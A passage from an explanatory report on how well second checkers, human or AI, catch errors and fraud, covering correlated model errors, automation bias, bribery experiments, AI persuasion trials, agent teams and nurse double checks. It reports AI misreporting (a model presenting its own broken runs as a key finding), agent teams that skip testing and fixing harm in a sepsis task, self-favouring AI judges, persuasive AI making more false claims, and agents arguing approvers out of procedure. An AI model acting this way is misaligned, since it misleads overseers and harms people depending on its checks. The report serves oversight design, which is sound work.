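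Researchers usually report a correlation, written ρ, instead of *b*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that two checkers with the same miss rate *q* have a joint miss rate of exactly *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). They tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on true and false claims. The average correlation between errors was 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With *q* = 0.1, a correlation of 0.28 gives a joint miss rate of 3.5%, so assuming *b* = 0.3 was realistic for these models.

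Pairing models from different developers helped less than one might expect. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. The formula suggests that this is because a fall in correlation of this size has a limited effect. At a miss rate of 10%, it would reduce the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. A company could get the same benefit by keeping the more correlated pair and lowering each model's miss rate from 10% to 8%.

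Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli estimated that human panels had about twice as many independent votes. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be reasonable disagreements.

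Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. This looks like the floor in the beta-factor model. But the result rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

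Using better models may not make a second approver's errors more independent of the first's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

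Models' errors may be correlated even when their overlap looks low. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that graded the work of AI agents and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either model, two independent checkers with miss rates of 10% would overlap by only about 5%. At the same miss rates, an overlap of 16% to 21% would correspond to a *b* of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

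Human checkers can come to share errors by asking the same model for advice. Suppose both follow its answer on the same half of the orders and judge the rest independently. If the model and both people each have a miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, even if the checkers never speak to each other.

It isn't clear how often this happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. That figure exaggerates their shared bias because the models were scored against the same uncertain outcomes. Even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper also tested whether models had influenced human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT's release. It found no significant effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect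 as small as the one it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had much less reason to copy them than an accounts clerk would have when approving 600 orders an hour.

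## Experiments on whether a second person catches errors and fraud

A formula cannot show how much people relax when a colleague shares their task, or how readily two colleagues agree to cheat, so researchers have studied both in experiments. Psychologists have had pairs of people monitor a machine that sometimes fails, and economists have let pairs earn money from bribes or lies.

### Two people watching an unreliable aid

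In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes testing 144 students on a simple flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. The students kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. An automated aid prompted them to act. It gave no prompt for six events that needed a response, and it gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told all the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

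On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between crews and individuals. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people who check independently should both miss only about 10%. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, Skitka would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but could have overlooked a small one.

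The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on. This handicap is fairly realistic, since most second approvers have other work to do. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something wrong had to speak up.

In a separate experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those who never had it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

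Training helped crews and individuals somewhat. Students who learned about automation bias and its typical errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect. These last two results are discouraging for AI products that rely on a written reminder to check the answer.

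Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the crew experiment in 2000. A companion study from 2001 found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots as well. Skitka notes that this study, a NASA simulation, had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

### Measuring how much people relax

Skitka counted errors, but error counts don't show whether crew members looked less carefully. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking directly. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to supervise a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Participants could check each of the system's 144 decisions by clicking on two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's performance counted.

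People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. Two partners together covered 125 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. Individuals left 22% of decisions unchecked and pairs left 13%, but a study of 36 people can easily fail to confirm a difference of that size, so the result doesn't prove that the second person was useless.

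The plant's automation never failed in that experiment. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek also counted how many failures people found. Those who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people check independently, a 25% drop in what each finds cancels the benefit of the second person only when someone working alone finds about 89% of failures. Below that rate, a pair should still find more failures than an individual.

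Cymek told other pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Members of these pairs checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures than individuals did. The result fits Cheng's model of collective punishment and supports scoring each checker individually on planted bad orders.

### Checking one after the other

In a wire room, the checker works after the maker, with the maker's entry in view. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested if it matters whether the second person can see the first person's answer. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the 320 images contained a target.

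In the first experiment, with 60 people, partners could not see each other's marks, and Cymek found no sign of social loafing. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that Cymek calculated for two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for individuals.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed a colleague had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for three quarters of the session and then to stop, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, people working alone spent 7.6, and first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their marks, spent 8.9. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore reflect extra effort by the first inspectors. After the marks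 stopped, pairs found 67% of the targets and individuals found 36%.

Seeing the first checker's answers did more harm when people were busy. In earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their effort substantially, while those who saw no ratings did not. Pairs still found more defects than individuals, whether or not the second checker could see the ratings.

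These results may overstate how well pairs perform, because Cymek's partners did not actually work together. In the mammogram study, the computers were not connected and Cymek combined the scores afterwards, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague or return a favour.

### When a robot checks first

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. Their 42 students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Here too, one of the two inspections was faked, since the robot only appeared to inspect the boards and the researchers had scripted its marks. It marked every defect correctly for three quarters of the session, then missed five.

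Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. The miss rate was about 15% in the first group and 34% in the second, although both groups spent the same time on the images and uncovered almost the whole surface. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. A company that audits its human reviewers by measuring minutes per review would not detect this difference.

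The robot and student together still did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left its correct marks in place, the two together missed about 2% of all defects, compared with about 20% for students working alone. That is a good reason to use the robot for routine quality control, but the 34% matters more for a reserved decision, because the human approver is there to catch the machine's errors.

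The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that AI's effect on social loafing varied.

### Bribing two officials

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, because two officials should be harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich.

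One player could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or a charity. Each group played ten rounds. In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the briber got no favour.

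Lone officials completed the corrupt exchange 25% of the time. At that rate, two officials deciding independently would both have agreed about 6% of the time. Although either official in a pair could veto the exchange, pairs completed it 47% of the time when each received as much as a lone official would, and 42% when they split the bribe.

Pairs were not necessarily greedier, since an exchange also counted as failed when the official took the bribe and did nothing in return. Schikora argues that pairs were better at recognising that a favour now would bring more bribes in later rounds. The result is still bad for an employer, because officials who keep corrupt bargains do more damage than those who cheat the briber.

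Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the two-person rule to the bribers instead, requiring two of them to agree before paying. The rule had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that Schikora's officials could talk to each other while the bribers could not. Horten therefore tested the effect of communication with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Without communication, officials individually accepted 50% of bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, the rate expected if they decided independently. When officials could chat for 30 seconds first, they individually accepted 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases.

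Talking mainly helped the two officials make the same choice, and hardly changed how willing each was to take a bribe. The correlation ρ, used for AI checkers in the previous section, rose from zero to about 0.56.

Horten's study is a student seminar paper. Its participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. The statistical test treated repeated choices by the same people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues found in two further experiments that conversation increased joint cheating, and that even seemingly innocuous conversation could contribute (*Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption*, 2023).

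### Lying together for profit

In Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration* (2015), the first of two players rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw this report, then rolled a die in private and reported a number too. In the main version, both players earned the number in euros if their reports matched, so two sixes paid €6 each. If the reports differed, neither player earned anything.

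Honest players would report a match in one round out of six. The experimenters could not see the dice, but they could compare the share of matches over 20 rounds with this figure. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often players reported a match when the dice did not match.

| Arrangement | Rounds with matching reports | Estimated share of non-matches reported as matches |
|---|---|---|
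| Honest reporting | 16.7% | 0% |
| Both players earn the matching number | 81.5% | 78% |
| Second player earns €6 for any match | 76.5% | 72% |
| Second player earns €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
| Second player earns €1 whatever happens | 41.5% | 30% |
| One person makes both rolls | 54.9% | 46% |

Each arrangement for pairs was tested with only 20 pairs, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the difference between pairs with a shared profit and people working alone was statistically significant. Half the second players with a shared profit reported a match in all 20 rounds. They included all five whose partner reported a six every time and five of the other 15.

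Paying the second player a fixed €1 greatly reduced lying but did not eliminate it. Some second players lied for a partner without gaining anything, which the supervisor on a fixed salary in Tirole's model would not do. Changing the first player's pay had nearly the same effect as changing the second player's, which suggests an employer could improve checking by removing the maker's bonus as well as the checker's.

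Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison in a UK experiment with 236 participants and got similar results. Doubling the payments made no significant difference. Adding £2 to every payment, including those for rounds without a match, appeared to reduce lying in the shared-profit version, but the evidence was weak.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, combined experiments of this kind, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants across 21 tasks. Leib describes joint dishonesty as contagious and reports that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm other people. But pooling such experiments is risky. In a critique of a different review, the blog Data Colada argued that even simple coin-flip studies can differ too much to combine. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as 81.5% against 54.9%, are more reliable because the participants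 come from the same pool and follow the same procedure.

### Keeping checkers separate and accountable

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether the two people gain from the same outcome, whether they can talk before deciding, and whether anyone can tell who did what. Weisel and Shalvi's players shared a profit and rolled in private, so they had a motive to lie and no reason to fear being caught. Cymek's participants gained nothing from missing a failure except an hour of easier work, and expecting to be scored individually was enough to keep them working.

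Accountability can be harder to create among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the correlation does not show that making pilots feel accountable would improve checking. An individual score may work better than a general warning because people know exactly what will be measured.

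Keeping approvers apart prevents them from coordinating, but it also stops them from sharing what they know, which would be dangerous in a cockpit. For decisions that can wait, an organisation can have both people record their answers separately and then discuss any disagreement, which is roughly how Potter and colleagues' ISE-T software works. The bribery experiments suggest that both answers should be recorded before the two people talk, and that neither person should be able to erase them.

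In 2004 the economist Klaus Abbink found that bribery was lower when bribers and officials changed partners every round than when they stayed in fixed pairs. This supports rotating officials away from the people who might bribe them. It is weaker evidence for rotating two approvers, since the officials in Horten's experiment changed partners every round and still coordinated when they could chat.

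These results suggest that the person who approves an AI agent's proposals should be paid the same whether or not a proposal goes through. If a sales team earns a bonus on every deal its agent closes, someone outside the team should approve the deals.

### From student volunteers to trained crews

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used students who had just learned the task. Missile crews and bank wire rooms work under different conditions, some of which make a second person more likely to catch errors and fraud than in the experiments, and some less likely.

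Errors were far more common in the laboratory than in most of the work that two-person control protects. Skitka's aid failed a dozen times in one session, whereas a missile officer may never see an unauthorised launch order in a whole career. Cymek cites earlier research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Cymek and colleagues also suspect that loafing is subtler in the laboratory than at work because volunteers know that researchers are studying them. For both reasons, real checkers may do worse than the students did.

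Training and screening, by contrast, should help. The U.S. Air Force requires each team member to be able to detect a wrong act promptly, while Skitka's students had only a short practice session. Real penalties can also be heavier. In Horten's game, a bribe that both officials accepted carried a 0.3% risk of exclusion from the remaining rounds with a payoff of zero, but a corrupt banker may go to prison. Leib's finding also suggests that pairs would be more honest about a missile launch, because the harm from a wrongful launch is much easier to imagine than the harm from a false die roll.

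Working relationships could make a second person more or less likely to catch errors and fraud. Colleagues who have worked together for years may notice unusual behaviour sooner, but Engdahl's Swedish cases show that loyalty and dependence can also stop them from checking at all. Most laboratory partners were strangers who would never meet again, and a student experiment cannot reproduce a checker's daily reliance on the maker's goodwill.

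Testing trained crews with planted errors during ordinary work would answer these questions better than another student experiment. Asking the crews afterwards is a poor substitute. When pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator study explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had never appeared.

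## Experiments on people who must judge what an AI proposes

The robot arm in Cymek's circuit-board experiment marked defects without giving reasons. But an AI agent can argue for every payment it proposes and answer questions about it, so the approver may get most of their evidence from the agent they are supposed to check. Persuasion trials measure how much such arguments sway people, and decision studies measure how well people judge AI advice.

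### How far an AI system can move opinions

In an early trial, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated online against another person or against GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If the chance of this was 50% in debates between people, it would be just under 65% against GPT-4. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant.

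Personal information mattered much less in a far larger set of trials. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition, and personal information added less than half a point. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

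These trials compared models with each other, not with human persuaders. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did compare models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade, but those people were online crowd workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results depended heavily on the model, the subject and whether people could talk with the model.

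Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while ordinary crowd workers moved them by 4.7 and AI moved them by about 14.

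The researchers then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also limited one version of the AI to sending messages about as long as a debater's, at about the same pace.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
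| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, so a company could make an agent less persuasive by capping the length of its explanations. It could also prevent the agent from chatting with the approver, because in the 2025 trials a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and few accounts clerks deal with anyone that persuasive.

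When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for elections, where people often have months to reconsider, but it does not help an approver who has already released a payment.

It is also unclear how a change of opinion translates into a decision to approve. The paper on the 2026 trials summarises earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. The trials did include one real decision about money, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

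### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 trials, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

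The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

In the 2026 trials, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

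An approver who spends one minute on each claim would need over half an hour to check 37 of them. A company could limit the agent to a few claims per proposal, each with a link to a record that the agent cannot edit. That would make the agent less persuasive and make it practical to check every claim.

### Whether people and AI decide better together

Persuasion trials measure how much people change their minds, but not whether the change improved their decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) addresses that question by pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. AI agents search for the studies and extract the numbers, and the pipeline adds new studies as they appear.

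People with AI performed better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers found this pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the losses in the 2024 analysis were particularly common in decision-making, while gains were more likely when people created content.

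A human approver can be worth having even when adding one to a good AI system lowers average performance, because that average can treat all errors as equal. Suppose an agent prepares 100 payments and five are bad. The approver stops three of the bad ones but also refuses six good ones. The agent alone would have made five errors, while the agent and approver together make eight (two bad payments and six wrong refusals). Wages aside, the approver is still worth having if a bad payment costs more than twice as much as a wrong refusal.

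Results also varied widely between the studies behind these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways. The finding suggests that giving the approver a separate job, such as calling the supplier, would work better than asking them to read the invoice the agent has already read.

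Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that when people received explanations and also learned how their decisions turned out, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When people received explanations without this feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

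Approvers often get little feedback, since a bad payment may not come to light for months. Planted bad orders would also help with this, because the company can tell approvers immediately whether they caught one.

### Judging a model that is usually right

In the experiments closest to an approver's work, participants judged answers from an AI system they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). Someone who approves an AI agent's payments knows much the same about the agent.

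In one study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model got wrong, which matters more for a reserved decision. A company could have the agent write the best case against each large payment, although an agent whose goal is to get the payment approved may write a weak one.

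In another study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this kind of error to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. GPT-4 also gave half the participants guidance on how to research its answers, but they did no better overall than the others.

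An approver who did some research has not necessarily made an independent check, because someone who starts from the agent's conclusion may search for support and find it. It would be safer for the approver to write down what the contract says before seeing the agent's proposal.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to catch. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their judgments less accurate.

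Working with AI may also weaken the skills that an approver needs. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, some of whom had AI help with arithmetic or reading comprehension. After about ten minutes they lost that help, and they then performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The participants were solving problems rather than reviewing solutions, so the effect on approvers may differ, but an approver who gives up easily is unlikely to pursue a small discrepancy in an invoice.

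### A voter and an officer with a checklist

Political persuasion trials probably overstate the risk of an AI swaying a trained officer who follows a strict procedure. Most political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, but a missile officer can check whether a code matches the authentication materials. A bank employee who calls the supplier on a number from the company's own files is in a similar position. Even a good argument from the agent doesn't change the result of either check.

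The protection depends on the officer following the procedure. An agent could argue that the supplier has changed its phone number, or that there is no time to call before the payment system closes. The officer then has to decide whether to make an exception, so the agent's persuasiveness matters again. The students in Skitka's study often followed instructions that contradicted gauges they knew to be right. The agent would have less room to argue if only someone who had not spoken to it could waive the call.

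A checklist also helps less as the question gets broader. Whether an account number matches the contract has a definite answer. An approver who must instead decide whether to buy from the supplier has no definite answer to find, which puts them in a position much closer to the voter's.

Expertise may make people somewhat harder for AI to persuade. In the 2026 trials, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a trained officer would respond. It also doesn't show how far AI moved informed people in total.

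Two other differences make the officer's position worse than the voter's. Participants in the 2026 trials on political attitudes averaged about four short conversations each, whereas an officer may approve proposals from the same agent for months and come to trust it. A mistaken officer may also release the payment alone, whereas a mistaken voter casts one vote among millions.

Recchia and colleagues' studies come closest to the officer's situation because their participants judged particular answers that were right or wrong. But the participants were not professionals and had no standard procedure to follow, and GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions, far more often than a useful payment agent would be. A better experiment would give bank employees their normal procedure and plant bad payments among an agent's proposals. For half of the employees, the agent would also argue for each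 payment. The difference in miss rates between the two groups would measure how much the arguments weaken the check.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

If human approvers are too slow or too easily persuaded, a company may want an AI agent as the second checker. Agents can still leave the checking to each other, even though they don't get bored. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model from Anthropic's Claude family.

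In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and spending too much. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

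Teams chose to miss more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

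Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points.

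That adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers also used another Claude model to label the behaviours, and told it how each run had turned out, which may have influenced the labels. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

The attempted remedies are more useful for designing approvals. The researchers tried giving each programmer its own reviewer, which is close to the maker-checker design. They also tried telling reviewers to focus on safety, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap.

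Teams did better when one programmer was the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. This helped with most of the models on the sepsis task, and was most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document. With both measures, the teams caught about as many cases as single agents did.

The safety lead resembles a pilot in command more than a second key holder, because it is responsible for the whole outcome and has the power to change it. This suggests that a company with several checking agents should have one of them check the whole payment, from contract to account number, instead of giving each agent one field. But the safety lead only brought the team back to the level of a single agent, which can also make bad choices. The safety lead also can't be accountable as a pilot is, so a reserved decision still needs a named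 person.

### Models that grade their own work

An AI checker may lack the skill to judge a task, or may be too lenient on its own work or that of a copy. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that shared this misunderstanding would probably approve the report.

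Self-preference, a model's favouritism towards its own work, seems common but not universal. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than other models ranked the same answers. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not a remedy. The study did not compare the rankings with doctors' rankings, so some of the favoured answers may have been better.

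By contrast, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias. Some apparent self-preference may also reflect a lack of ability. A model that cannot solve a problem may write a wrong answer and then miss the error, just as it would in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for this and found that self-preference almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but most of the 11 models still favoured their own answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

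A company loses the money whether a checker approves a bad payment through favouritism or incompetence, but the remedy depends on the cause. A checker from another developer should help with favouritism, but it may not help if both models have trouble judging the same payments. The company can test whether it helps by planting bad orders, especially if they include real mistakes made by its own agent.

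## How checking works in daily practice

Hospitals have required a second check on many drugs for decades, and researchers have followed nurses on their rounds to see how they carry it out. Accident files provide evidence about checking in aviation, and developers of AI agents have logs of every approval.

### Double checks on a children's ward

In 2016 observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check most drugs independently. The second nurse had to confirm details such as the order, the dose calculation and the amount in the syringe without first hearing what to expect. A reviewer then compared each recorded dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked.

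The nurses double-checked nearly all of the 3,563 doses the policy covered, but few of these checks were independent. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse told the other what to expect, which researchers call a primed check. The nurses independently checked only 36 doses, or 1%. For the remaining 6.5%, they skipped all or part of the check.

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. These numbers are high partly because an error meant any departure, other than in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133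 hours of work a day across the hospital.

Checks that nurses chose to do had better results. Hospital policy generally let nurses decide whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, and they checked about a quarter. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions might likewise benefit more from being able to call a colleague when in doubt than from having to find one for every request.

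Other hospital studies are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 of them and found that staff followed the double-checking policy for 52% to 97% of doses. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

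*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses in two-hour simulations with planted medication errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair missed 33.7% of errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, so adding a second nurse brought about half the expected improvement.

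Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, but nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair, a sign of social loafing.

A second nurse also has to recognise a mistake when looking at it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and noticed nothing wrong.

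Some researchers now want to end mandatory double checks. Their article in Hospital + Healthcare, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after a hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase.

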